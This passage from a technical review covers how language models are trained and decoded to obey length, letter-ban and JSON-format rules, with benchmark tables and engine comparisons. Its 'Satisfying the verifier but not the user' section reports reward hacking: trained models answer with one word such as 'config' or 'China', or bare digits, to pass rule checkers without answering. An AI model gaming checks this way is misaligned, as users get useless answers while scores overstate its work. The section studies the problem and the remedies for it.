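If poor tracking is the cause, teaching a model to count should help. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, tested this with a training method whose name is short for Length-Aware Reinforcement Fine-Tuning. It combines a reward for the right length with counting exercises:

1. The model writes four answers to a prompt with a target of c words.
2. A program counts the words L in each answer and gives it a reward of max(0, 1 − |L − c| / c).
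3. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
4. The program adds a question to each saved answer, asking how many words the text has, and the model learns to predict the true number.

Training minimizes the sum of the loss from the reward and λ times the loss from the counting exercises. The weight λ starts at 0.01 and falls to zero during training.

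For example, suppose the target is 100 words and the four answers are 80, 95, 110 and 150 words long. Their rewards are 0.8, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, which average about 0.79. Training makes the 150-word answer less likely, but that answer can still be used as a counting exercise whose solution is 150. The 80-word answer becomes slightly more likely despite being 20% too short, because its reward is above the group's average.

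The table gives LIFEBench scores on exact targets below 4,000 words.

| Model | Before training | Length reward only | LARFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 46.0 | 54.1 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8 | 70.9 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.9 | 64.0 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9 | 67.4 | 77.5 |

These are large gains for small models, and about two thirds of the total comes from the reward alone.

Zhang, Du and colleagues also trained models on the counting exercises without any reward for length. This barely changed how well the models hit targets, with Qwen2.5 3B going from 46.0 to 46.8 and Llama 3.2 3B from 40.9 to 40.7. The researchers call this a "cognition-action gap", meaning that a model can learn to recognize a length without learning to produce it. When they then added the reward, these models scored 3.9 points higher on average than models trained with the reward alone.

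The results suggest that such a gap exists, but they weaken the paper's broader claim that a missing sense of length is the fundamental problem. If it were, the counting exercises should have helped more on their own, and the reward should have helped less without them.

The researchers also trained probes to predict the length of Qwen2.5 7B's answer from its internal numbers. At the first token of the answer, the probes worked best on the LARFT version, which the researchers interpret as better planning. But these probes may only be detecting what the prompt asks for, as may the probes that predicted shorter answers under a ban. The LARFT version follows the requested length more closely, so detecting that length could be enough to predict its answers better.

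Scores on other tests also fell. The paper reports that the largest drop on general knowledge, mathematics and science tests was 2 points, but its own results show Llama 3.1 8B falling from 82.5% to 74.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The score fell to 74.2% with the length reward alone, so the counting exercises probably didn't cause the drop.

### Writing a countdown

A model can also keep count in its visible output. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, introduced a prompt, CAPEL, that tells the model to write a numbered marker before each word and count down to zero. A five-word sentence would look like this:

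```
<5>Soft <4>rain <3>falls <2>on <1>roofs. <0>
```

A program then deletes the markers. Each marker is one less than the last and the text ends at zero, so the model never has to track how many words it has written.

Xie and Lee asked for texts of 1 to 1,000 words on any topic. The table shows how often the length was exactly right.

| Model | Plain request | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.9% | 94.2% |
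| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 72.1% |
| o4-mini | 41.6% | 51.2% |

The reasoning model o4-mini gained little, and its average deviation rose from 4% to 48% because it sometimes refused or stopped after a few countdown markers. Xie and Lee suspect the countdown resembled an attempt to extract the model's hidden reasoning.

Results were weaker on more realistic tasks. On MT-Bench-LI, a set of varied user requests with exact lengths, GPT-4.1 complied 74.9% of the time (up from 9.7%) according to both of the paper's results tables, although the abstract gives a figure of over 95%. On LIFEBench's exact targets, GPT-4.1's compliance rose from 4.5% to 39.1%. Most of the remaining errors were outputs one word or character short, typically because the model had merged a marker with the word beside it.

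The countdown for a 100-word answer needs 101 markers. If each marker takes three tokens, the countdown adds about 300 tokens to a text that would otherwise need about 130.

The countdown can also hurt the writing. On MT-Bench-LI, a judge model's average rating of GPT-4.1 fell from 4.84 to 4.06 out of 10, even though the markers had been removed before judging. GPT-4o's rating hardly changed, and the three Qwen3 models' ratings rose. Letting GPT-4.1 write a free draft before the countdown raised its rating to 5.33, with the length exactly right 66.9% of the time. The draft makes the output even longer, but drafting first still seems better for most purposes.

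### Do models have an internal counter?

Xie and Lee argue that the countdown is necessary because models can't reliably keep an internal count. As evidence, they gave 11 models sentences of one to ten words and asked how many words each one had. Accuracy was at least 95% for sentences of one or two words but averaged below 20% for sentences of ten.

The question in this test was "How many tokens are in the sentence above?", but the correct answer was the number of words. A model that took "tokens" literally would often be marked wrong for a reasonable answer, especially when the sentence was long.

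In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a counter inside Claude 3.5 Haiku by studying how it handles text with a fixed line width. Predicting a line break depends on how many characters the line already contains, how many fit, and how long the next word is. In one prompt, the line had 42 characters out of a maximum of about 50. That left room for "tin" but not for "aluminum", and the model correctly predicted a line break before "aluminum".

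Several components near the start of the model together estimate the number of characters in the current line. They roughly multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by four, the average number of characters per token, and then correct for unusually long or short tokens. Later components compare the result with the width of earlier lines.

A probe could recover the number of characters in a line, for lines of up to 150 characters, with a typical error of about five. To test whether the model uses this count, the researchers replaced its internal representation of 42 characters with the average representations of other counts, and its prediction of a line break changed accordingly. Removing the count seriously worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

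So at least one model has an internal counter and uses it, which means the strong version of Xie and Lee's claim, that models have no such counter, is wrong. The weaker version is more plausible, because this counter is approximate. Five characters is about one English word, and the internal signals for different counts overlap more as the line gets longer. The researchers also disrupted the counter by inserting "@@", which marks positions in some records of code changes. Part of the counter then responded as it does at the start of a line, and the model no longer predicted a line break.

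It is not known whether models use something similar to hit a word count. Claude learned line widths from a huge number of examples in old emails, source code and court rulings, and its count restarts at every line. To write 500 words, a model would have to count words instead of characters and keep the count going for the whole text. An approximate counter would explain why models often miss a ten-word target by one word and miss longer targets by more.

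### Letting a program count

The most direct remedy is to have a program do the counting. Xiao and colleagues paused the model at the end of each sentence and inserted the true length so far, with a prompt explaining what the number meant. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. A text succeeds if it is within ten words of a word target or matches a sentence target exactly.

| Task | Target | Prompt only | With running count |
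|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of government reports | words | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Summaries of government reports | sentences | 35.6% | 79.5% |
| Short biographies | words | 8.6% | 73.7% |
| Short biographies | sentences | 26.4% | 97.9% |

Judged quality barely changed in the word-target tests. The improvement in length accuracy confirms that tracking is a large part of the problem, but the summaries still missed their word targets by 21 words on average. After the last update, the model has to write a final sentence of exactly the right length without help. With a sentence target, it only has to stop, which is probably why results for sentence targets are much better.

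The method was less successful on general questions. When Qwen3-8B had to answer in a set number of tokens, the method raised the share of answers within ten tokens of the target from 9% to 37%, but lowered their quality rating from 7.8 to 6.8. Aiming for the target length sometimes made the answer worse. Further training on texts with running counts raised the rating to 8.0 and the share to 48%.

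In MarkerGen, a method by Yuan and colleagues, the model plans and writes a draft before dealing with length. It then rewrites the draft while a program inserts word counts, which become more frequent towards the end. For a 200-word text, they appear after 100, 150 and 175 words, and so on. If the rewrite still misses the requested length, the model tries again.

MarkerGen reduced Llama 3.1 70B's average length error from 11.1% to 3.2% on news summaries and from 10.4% to 2.6% on stories. The baseline was strong, since it could write several texts and keep the one closest to the target. Xiao and colleagues found much lower quality when they tested their own reconstruction of MarkerGen, which may not match the original.

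Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared several remedies on one model, Qwen2.5 7B, using exact token targets. Their own method adds a second network that predicts how much text is left. Its training target after each token is:

−(1 − γ^r)

Here r is the number of tokens remaining, and γ is a constant slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, the value is −0.99 when 500 tokens remain, −0.63 when 100 remain and −0.10 when 10 remain. At each step, the decoder takes a set of likely next tokens and picks the one whose predicted remaining length is closest to the number of tokens needed to reach the target.

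| Method | Passes | Average deviation | Length score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 | 71% | 30.9 |
| Countdown (CAPEL) | 1 | 141% | 28.8 |
| Length-predicting network | 1 | 44% | 64.8 |
| Write eight texts, keep the closest | 8 | 29% | 58.1 |
| Report the count between segments | 8 | 16% | 66.6 |
| Revise repeatedly, with checks on length and quality | 8 | 14% | 71.3 |
| Repeated revision plus the network | 8 | 6% | 83.6 |

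The countdown may have failed here because the model was small and the targets were in tokens, which are harder to separate with markers than words are. The length-predicting network needs access to the model's next-token probabilities and makes writing about 1.9 times slower, even after the researchers skipped the steps where the next token was fairly certain.

Repeated revision works with any chatbot. Xie and Lee let GPT-4.1 redraft each answer up to 15 times while it could see its earlier attempts. Revision produced the exact word count 67.4% of the time, compared with 74.9% for the countdown, but its answers were rated higher for quality (5.78 versus 4.06). It took about eight rounds per answer on average.

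## Can training teach a model to obey these rules?

Keeping a running count or writing repeated drafts takes extra work every time someone uses a model. Training a model to follow the rules would avoid that work, but most training doesn't directly reward models for following them.

### What next-token training rewards

For a text made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, next-token training minimizes this loss:

loss = −∑ ln P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to n

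Each token adds its own term to the training loss, and that term is small if the model gave the token a high probability. But a whole text fails a letter ban if the banned letter appears even once.

Suppose a model has to write 300 words without a certain letter and has a 99.9% chance of avoiding it at each word. If the words are independent, the probability that the whole text complies is:

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

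So a model that is almost perfect word by word still breaks the rule in about one text out of four.

Training barely penalizes a model for giving forbidden words a small probability. If the model gives them a total probability of 0.1% at each word of a compliant 300-word training text, this adds about 0.001 to the loss per word, or 0.3 in total. Suppose everything else that is hard to predict about the text adds 2 per word, or 600 in total. Raising the model's per-word reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% would raise compliance from 74% to 97%, but it would lower the loss by only 0.27 out of about 600. Better predictions of topic and style can lower it far more.

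A lower loss doesn't guarantee a better starting point for later training. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a reasoning task about graphs. The models' loss kept falling, but their coverage, meaning how reliably they gave good answers a reasonable probability, sometimes got worse. Coverage also predicted better than loss whether a model would succeed at least once in many attempts.

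### When slips aren't independent

The figure of 74% depends on every word being a separate risk. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that this assumption is wrong for long texts in general, because a few key tokens carry most of the risk. They propose this formula for a text of n tokens, k of which are key:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Here e_key is the error rate for key tokens and e_non is the error rate for all other tokens. In one study they cite, about 9% of tokens were key tokens. They built the formula from other people's findings and haven't fitted it to data.

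Concentrating the risk in fewer words doesn't by itself change the compliance rate. The 300-word text has 0.3 slips on average. If all that risk falls on 27 words, each has a 1.1% chance of a slip, and the text still complies about 74% of the time. The formula gives a higher compliance rate for long texts only if key tokens become rarer as the text grows. That may be true of the facts in an essay, but it's doubtful for a letter ban, because every new sentence needs words that might contain the letter.

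Clustering matters more, because when slips cluster, the average slip rate can make compliance look worse than it is. If one text in ten has three slips and the others have none, the average is 0.3 slips per text, but 90% of texts comply. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that models make more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes are in the context, which could produce such clusters. Reasoning reduces this effect.

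For an exact word count, the calculation doesn't apply at all, since no single word breaks the rule.

### Learning the style instead of the rule

Fine-tuning a model on examples that all obey a rule may not teach it the rule. Lu, West and colleagues (2020), in *NEUROLOGIC DECODING*, argued that fine-tuning leaves the goal under-specified. It makes texts like the examples more likely, but a model can achieve much of this by picking up their style, without learning the rule they share.

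Researchers tested this on CommonGen, a task in which a model gets about four words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw", and must use them all in one sentence. With ten times more training data, GPT-2 included only modestly more of the required words. After training on the full set of over 32,000 word groups, it included 82.2% of them on average. If it included each word independently at that rate, only about 46% of sentences with four required words would contain all four.

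A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on a collection of over a million recipes had the same problem. It mentioned 86.5% of the ingredients it was given and added others that weren't on the list.

Another of their experiments confirms that fine-tuning can improve a model's style without teaching it the rule. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the CommonGen sentences without showing it the required words. Its sentences became more like the human ones (a standard similarity score rose from 4.1 to 9.5), but the share of required words it used hardly changed, from 8.3% to 9.3%. That share was bound to stay about the same, since the model couldn't know which words to use.

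However, fine-tuning with the words included raised that share from 8.3% to 82.2%, so it also taught most of the rule. BART, another model of that period, reached 95.0% with the same training data. The objective therefore can't explain all of GPT-2's failures.

Fine-tuning can also work well when the rule never changes. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), fine-tuning raised compliance with a fixed set of rules about avoiding ingredients from 4% to 90%. But the models got worse at listing these rules when asked, naming an average of 0.16 out of five, down from 0.48. Reinforcement learning with a reward for avoidance raised compliance to the same level, but the models named even fewer rules (0.07 out of five), which the paper attributes to the model learning to suppress certain tokens. Suppressing those tokens does not help when a user bans a different word.

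### Why preference training can miss a violation

If the person or model judging responses for preference training overlooks a broken rule, training can reinforce the response that broke it.

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judge models overlook violations. The researchers collected 6,011 responses to 842 instructions with about five rules each. People marked whether each response followed each rule, except where a program could check it. The researchers then asked the judge models to do the same.

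The table gives F1 scores for detecting violations. F1 combines the share of a judge's reported violations that are real with the share of real violations it reports. A perfect judge scores 1.

| Judge | Detecting violations (F1) |
|---|---|
| People | 0.744 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.610 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.496 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.335 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.151 |

The judges' F1 scores for recognizing *followed* rules are much higher, at 0.75 to 0.91, but a judge that approved everything would score roughly 0.85 because the responses followed 74.6% of the rules.

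Dedicated reward models, which developers often use for preference training, were the worst judges. Wen and colleagues measured the correlation between each judge's ranking of the responses and the human ranking, where 1 means the rankings are identical and around 0 means they are unrelated. The best dedicated reward model scored 0.133, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.513.

Judges probably handle countable rules better than these figures suggest, because the benchmark also covers style and social situations, and judges did better on numbers and formats. But people missed violations too, so human preferences don't solve the problem.

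Perfect judging wouldn't be enough either. In one experiment, *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* used verifiers to build preference pairs in which the preferred response satisfied every rule in the prompt and the other broke at least one. A Tülu 3 model trained on these pairs scored 79.7% on IFEval, while a copy trained by reinforcement learning on the same prompts scored 89.7%. On IFBench, which tests unfamiliar rules, the scores were much closer, at 29.3% and 30.6%.

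One likely reason for the IFEval gap is that each preference pair needs a compliant response, and the five models that wrote the responses rarely produced one for the harder prompts. Of the responses that satisfied every rule, 54% answered a prompt with one rule and 2% answered a prompt with five.

### Putting the rule in the reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes compliance part of the objective. In a simple version, the reward for a response y to a prompt with n rules is:

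r(y) = (v₁(y) + … + vₙ(y)) / n

Each vᵢ is 1 if the response satisfies rule i and 0 if it doesn't. With a single rule, the average reward is the compliance rate, and a 300-word response with one forbidden letter gets a reward of 0.

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, the model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely, as in LARFT's length training. This works only if some responses do better than others. A model that complies 10% of the time will succeed at least once in 16 attempts on about 81% of prompts, but at a compliance rate of 0.1%, that falls to 1.6%. With a single rule, the model learns nothing from the remaining prompts because all 16 responses fail and earn the same reward. Chen and colleagues emphasize coverage because later training needs a model that already produces good responses occasionally.

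The researchers made roughly 60,000 to 100,000 prompts for most experiments by adding rules to ordinary instructions. They used IFEval's 25 rules and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench. The table shows results for Tülu 3 8B, with training starting from the preference-trained version.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, familiar rules | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| – length | 68.6% | 89.3% |
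| – keywords | 79.3% | 95.4% |
| IFBench, unfamiliar rules | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| – counts | 45.3% | 53.1% |
| – format | 35.2% | 64.3% |
| – words | 7.0% | 48.1% |
| – sentences | 13.3% | 36.7% |
| AlpacaEval 2, general answer quality | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 84.3% | 83.2% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 68.7% | 66.4% |

The model improved on unfamiliar rules, so it learned more than the rules it trained on. The training and test rules are related, however, because the researchers designed the training rules to teach skills that models lacked, such as counting and copying. Training on several rules per prompt also helped, even though IFBench prompts have at most two.

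Developers have since adopted this kind of training. The recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) includes 14,000 prompts with rules that Python code can check, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a 24.7% gain on IFBench during reinforcement learning.

The drop on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judges answers to general requests, is the main warning sign in the table.

### Satisfying the verifier but not the user

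*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* includes a prompt about how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. The response had to contain certain keywords, at least 972 words and at least six highlighted sections. The trained model kept repeating the required keywords in bold and never answered the question.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports more cases like this. When a user asked what a piece of code did and limited each word to five uses, a trained model replied only "config". Both responses could earn full marks from a verifier that checks only the rules. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

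Yoon and colleagues trained three small models on the IFBench researchers' data, two of them both with and without reasoning. Across these five settings, average compliance on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but the average rating GPT-5.6 Sol gave the answers fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable when a rule is strict. But ratings also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had complied before training and still did so afterwards. The rules can't have forced that drop, because the earlier answers already satisfied them. (On prompts where training turned a failure into a pass, ratings fell by 2.05 points.)

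Shorter answers are a large part of this. Qwen3-1.7B's average response shrank from 485 tokens to 152. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) report a similar drop in *LIFT*, where they trained Qwen 2.5 7B on the IFBench researchers' rules. The model's median answer length fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. When asked for a chapter of alternate history about the Chinese revolution of 1911, with no word used more than four times, the model wrote only "China" and received the full reward.

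Much larger models do this too. DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one IFBench request scored 9.33 out of 10 from three judge models when the prompt had no added rule. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model returned little more than the digits 0 to 4, which satisfied the verifier but scored 2.00 for quality. Among the frontier models that Yoon and colleagues tested, those with the highest compliance tended to lose the most quality when the prompt included a rule. A leaderboard that counts only compliance can therefore favour models that give worse answers.

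### What it costs to protect the answer

The usual remedy is to reward something besides compliance. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* added a reward model that rates the whole response. A response that satisfied at least one rule gained 1 point if its rating was above a threshold and lost 0.5 points if it was not.

Yoon and colleagues avoided using a second model. They reasoned from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a response y to a request x with rules c:

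ln P(y | x, c) = ln P(c | x, y) + ln P(y | x) + a constant

The first term is high when a response follows the rules, and the second is high when the response is a likely answer to the request alone. The verifier covers only the first. Simply adding a reward for the second made Qwen3-1.7B write long, repetitive texts, because repetition is easy to predict.

Their method, CALIF, therefore sets a range for a response's average log-probability per token, given the request alone. Before training, the model answers each request once with the rules, which sets the lower limit, and once without them, which sets the upper limit. A response within the range gets a small bonus if it satisfies at least one rule. A response above the upper limit gets nothing, even if it complies.

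Goldstein and colleagues included content requirements in the reward, such as explaining how a championship began, and used Gemma 4 31B to judge whether responses met them. The judge was lenient, passing 45 of 78 responses that people had marked as failing, but its checks were enough to prevent the collapse into very short answers.

The table compares these remedies with training on rules alone. Each study measures quality differently, so only comparisons within a study are meaningful.

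| Model and reward | IFBench | Quality measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Tülu 3 8B** | | **AlpacaEval 2** |
| Before training | 25.5% | 33.5 |
| Rules only | 44.6% | 21.3 |
| Rules and reward model | 30% | 31.6 |
| **Average of five settings** | | **Rating out of 10** |
| Before training | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Rules only | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | | **AdvancedIF** |
| Before training | 27.0% | 39.2% |
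| Rules only | 43.0% | 37.4% |
| Rules and content | 27.8% | 40.1% |

In all three studies, the remedy protected quality but lost most of the gain on IFBench. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* calls its loss slight, which is fair for IFEval (86.1% instead of 92.2%) but not for IFBench. Goldstein and colleagues' result is weaker evidence because their training data used other kinds of rules and much longer documents. On their own benchmark, the model improved from 42.3% to 82.2%.

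Training with a judge model can improve compliance. *VerIF* (2025) combined program checks with a judge model during training, and the resulting model scored 84.5% on IFEval. The score was 74.7% when the model was trained without the judge and 76.2% when it was trained without the program checks.

### Is the objective at fault, or the model's ability?

Reinforcement learning reinforces responses that a model already produces, without making the model bigger. Tülu's compliance with word rules rises from 7% to 48% with this training, so its earlier failures must have been partly due to training that didn't target compliance. The length reward in LARFT supports the same conclusion.

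But some of that gain came from writing less, and a one-word reply doesn't show that a model can explain code within a word limit. Judging by CALIF, roughly 43% of the gain remains when answers must also stay good (7.7 points, compared with 17.9 from training on rules alone). A better method might keep more of the gain, since CALIF also withholds rewards from some good answers.

Other results suggest limits in ability. After training, Tülu 3 8B still failed more than half of IFBench's prompts. It also did worse when tested on a different range of values from the one it was trained on, such as limits of 1 to 20 sentences after training on limits of 20 to 40. Training on a wider range that included the test values solved this.

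Letting a model reason at length may also help. Llama 3.1 8B, trained directly from the base model with a prompt that encouraged reasoning and a limit of 10,240 tokens, reached 54.1% on IFBench. Tülu 3 8B, which is built on the same base model, reached 44.6%. The two runs also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

In small models, then, the training objective seems to explain much of the failure to comply, but complying while also answering well depends on ability too. How much each factor matters in the largest models is harder to judge because developers rarely publish which rules they train on. Yoon and colleagues cite DeepSeek V4 Pro as one of the models trained with reinforcement learning to follow instructions, yet it made more genuine slips than any other model in Vasileva's lipogram test.

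## How can a decoder force text to fit a format?

A decoder can rule out a forbidden token completely, which training cannot do. It uses a *token mask*, which sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero before the decoder picks the next token.

### Removing every token with an e

The simplest mask is a fixed filter on the vocabulary. *Most Language Models can be Poets too* (Roush, Basu and colleagues, 2023) presented Constrained Text Generation Studio, a writing assistant with 21 filters that users can combine. Its letter filter removes every token that contains the banned letter, as in the rewriting of *The Great Gatsby*.

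They tested the filter with GPT-2 on text without the letter e: *Gadsby*, Georges Perec's *A Void* and most of Christian Bök's *Eunoia*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

| GPT-2 | Errors, no filter | Errors, filter | Perplexity, no filter | Perplexity, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 28.2% | 0% | 237.4 | 211.5 |
| Fine-tuned, 5 passes over the data | 0.5% | 0% | 78.2 | 78.0 |
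| Fine-tuned, 20 passes over the data | 0.3% | 0% | 75.6 | 75.1 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the errors, but four times as much of it still left a few. The filter removed them all.

Filtering was bound to improve perplexity because the test books contain no e. Removing the tokens with an e and sharing out their probability can only make the right tokens more likely. The improvement doesn't show that the filtered model writes better. Roush and colleagues noticed that models sometimes produced gibberish, repetition or computer code when the filters removed many likely tokens.

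Filters for whole words are harder to build. The studio can also require a rhyme or a syllable count, but these filters treat each token as a word, so they fail on rare words made of several tokens.

### Discouraging a letter

A decoder can also make a letter less likely without banning it. Kaliosis and Pavlopoulos (2025), in *Learning to Align*, developed a method called FADA-GD, mainly for reading old manuscripts, where letter frequencies vary by century. During beam search, it scores each partial text like this:

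score = λ × ln P(text) − (1 − λ) × W

W is the distance between the text's letter frequencies and a set of target frequencies, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that balances the two terms. For a lipogram, the target frequency of the banned letter is zero.

In the paper's test, Llama 3.1 wrote stories on 30 topics. The penalty lowered the violation rate from 10.60% to 8.66% for e, from 6.48% to 5.73% for a, and from 3.02% to 2.50% for l. The paper defines this rate as the share of outputs that contain the letter, but 30 outputs can't give a share of 10.60%. The figures look more like each letter's share of the characters in ordinary English, where e makes up about 12% of letters and somewhat less if spaces count. If so, Llama hardly avoided the letters, with or without the penalty.

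Another problem with the published formula for W is that it sorts both lists of frequencies before comparing them. Swapping the frequencies of e and z in a text would leave the text's penalty unchanged, so the formula doesn't single out the banned letter.

### From a rule to a mask

For most rules, the set of allowed tokens changes as the text grows. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) defines the mask as allowing an ordinary token if the text can still be completed validly after adding it, and the end-of-sequence token if the text is already valid.

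A program can't try every continuation, so for simple patterns it uses a *finite automaton*. This is a fixed set of states with arrows between them, each labelled with the characters that lead from one state to the next. The decoder then works like this:

1. Convert the rule into an automaton that reads one character at a time.
2. From the current state, run the characters of each token through the automaton. A token is allowed if there is an arrow for every character and the text can still be completed.
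3. Set the probability of all other tokens to zero.
4. Rescale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one.
5. Choose a token, move the automaton along by that token's characters, and repeat.

Suppose the answer must be a whole-number percentage, written as one or more digits followed by "%". The automaton needs three states. Suppose also that the vocabulary has only six tokens ("4", "42", "2%", "%", "%." and "about") plus the end-of-sequence token.

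| State | Allowed tokens |
|---|---|
| Start | "4", "42", "2%" |
| At least one digit | "4", "42", "2%", "%" |
| Percent sign written | end-of-sequence token only |

The token "2%" takes the automaton from the start to the last state in one step. The token "%." is never allowed because nothing may follow the percent sign.

Suppose the model starts by giving "about" a probability of 0.5, "42" 0.3, "4" 0.1, "%" 0.05, "%." 0.03 and "2%" 0.02. The allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.42. Dividing by this total raises "42" to 0.71, "4" to 0.24 and "2%" to 0.05. If the decoder picks "42", the next mask comes from the second row of the table. (The rescaling can also change how likely whole texts are relative to each other, which is a separate problem.)

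### Why JSON needs a stack

Brackets in JSON can be nested to any depth, and each closing bracket must match the most recent open one. An automaton with a fixed number of states can't keep track of an unlimited number of open brackets. A *pushdown automaton* can, because it also has a stack, which here is a list of the brackets still open. It adds each opening bracket to the end of the list and removes it when the matching closing bracket appears.

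After `{"sky": ["dark", "wet"`, for example, the stack holds `{` with `[` on top, so `]` may come next but `}` may not. The token `]}` is also allowed, because it closes both brackets in the right order. The same token would be an error after `[["dark", "wet"`, even though both texts end in `["dark", "wet"`.

Many tokens combine several punctuation marks. In *LLGuidance*, Moskal, Nori and colleagues give the example of Llama's tokenizer, which has a single token for `":"` that closes one string, adds a colon and opens another.

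Developers usually describe the JSON they want with a *JSON schema*, which lists the keys an object may have, the type of each value and any further limits. Software called an engine turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building valid text, and computes the masks from that grammar. Some schemas have a fixed depth and don't need a stack, but a schema for a web page might need one because it lets each element contain more elements of the same kind.

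### How engines keep masking fast

The direct method is very slow. At every step, it parses the entire text so far once for each candidate token, and current vocabularies have 128,000 to 262,000 tokens (*GRID*, 2026). Engines avoid most of this work in different ways.

Outlines converts a schema into a regular expression (a pattern like the one for percentages) and computes the mask for every state of the automaton in advance. The decoder then only has to look up each mask, but the preparation can take a long time.

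XGrammar uses a stack. For each position in the grammar, it sorts tokens in advance into those that are always allowed, those that are never allowed, and those, like `]}`, whose validity depends on the stack. While the model writes, XGrammar has to check only the last group.

The engine llguidance computes masks as it goes. It stores the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch, and skips a whole branch once its beginning breaks the rule. Moskal and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that allows only digits and these 12 tokens:

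a, ab, an, and, ant, 1, 10, 103, 108, 1e, 1e1, 1e2

Rejecting "a" also rules out the four tokens that start with it, and rejecting "1e" rules out "1e1" and "1e2", so the engine makes six checks instead of twelve.

This works well when the rule allows few tokens, but inside a JSON string almost any token may come next. llguidance therefore groups ordinary text tokens in advance and allows a whole group at once. Moskal and colleagues found that, of about two million masks, 45% allowed at most 2% of the vocabulary, while 54% allowed at least 85% and could use this shortcut. The remaining masks, under 2% of the total, took 24% of the computing time.

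An engine can also skip the mask and let the decoder draw a token first. If the token breaks the rule, the decoder removes it and draws again. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, found this more than three times as fast as preparing masks for their task, in which the pattern changed after every piece of a program. This is partly because models usually write valid code, so the first draw is normally fine.

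### How fast are they now?

A mask adds almost no delay if it is ready before the model's probabilities are. Engines can compute it on the CPU while the GPU runs the model, which gives them between 0.1 and 10 milliseconds to finish, according to Moskal and colleagues. They report that llguidance takes about 0.05 milliseconds on average.

*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, August 2026) introduced PSC, a method that works out in advance which parser stacks allow which tokens. It then needs to check the stack only once per step, however large the vocabulary is. The table shows average times per mask with Llama 3's tokenizer.

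| Engine | JSON schemas | Java code |
|---|---|---|
| XGrammar | 26 ms | 310 ms |
| llguidance | 0.07 ms | 1.4 ms |
| PSC | 0.002 ms | 0.002 ms |

In exchange, PSC needs preparation time, which was 28 seconds for an average JSON schema, about 8 minutes for Java and 1.3 hours for SQL. This preparation makes sense for a programming language, whose grammar rarely changes, but not for a schema that a developer uses once.

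XGrammar's time per mask varies widely around its average. Moskal and colleagues found that half of its masks took less than 0.008 milliseconds, while others took tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

Preparation time matters most for agents, which may have hundreds of tools, each with its own schema. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reduces it by preparing masks only when the model reaches the relevant part of the grammar, and by reusing parts that different schemas share. Preparation took about 10 milliseconds, compared with over 1,000 for the original XGrammar, and responses took at most 6% longer than without constraints. In this test, llguidance needed 0.25 milliseconds per token for one tool format and over 1 millisecond for another.

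Each group of researchers found its own engine fastest on tests it had chosen, so these rankings aren't very reliable. But several engines now seem fast enough for JSON that speed is rarely a reason to avoid them.

Constrained decoding can save time. In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) measured 6.4 milliseconds per token with Guidance, the library that uses llguidance, and 15.4 milliseconds without constraints. When the schema leaves only one possible continuation, such as the name of a required key, Guidance inserts it without running the model. However, the first token took 0.24 seconds with Guidance, compared with 0.10 seconds without constraints.

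### Which schemas do they support?

JSONSchemaBench contains nearly 10,000 schemas from real software. Geng and colleagues counted how many schemas each engine accepted and how many of those it produced valid output for in a single attempt. Preparing the grammar and writing the output could each take up to 40 seconds. The table covers GitHub schemas with 10 to 30 fields (easy) and 100 to 500 fields (hard), and gives each count as a share of all schemas in the group.

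| Engine | Easy, accepted | Easy, valid output | Hard, accepted | Hard, valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100% | 65% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 90% | 86% | 60% | 41% |
| XGrammar | 91% | 79% | 69% | 28% |
| llama.cpp | 85% | 75% | 61% | 39% |
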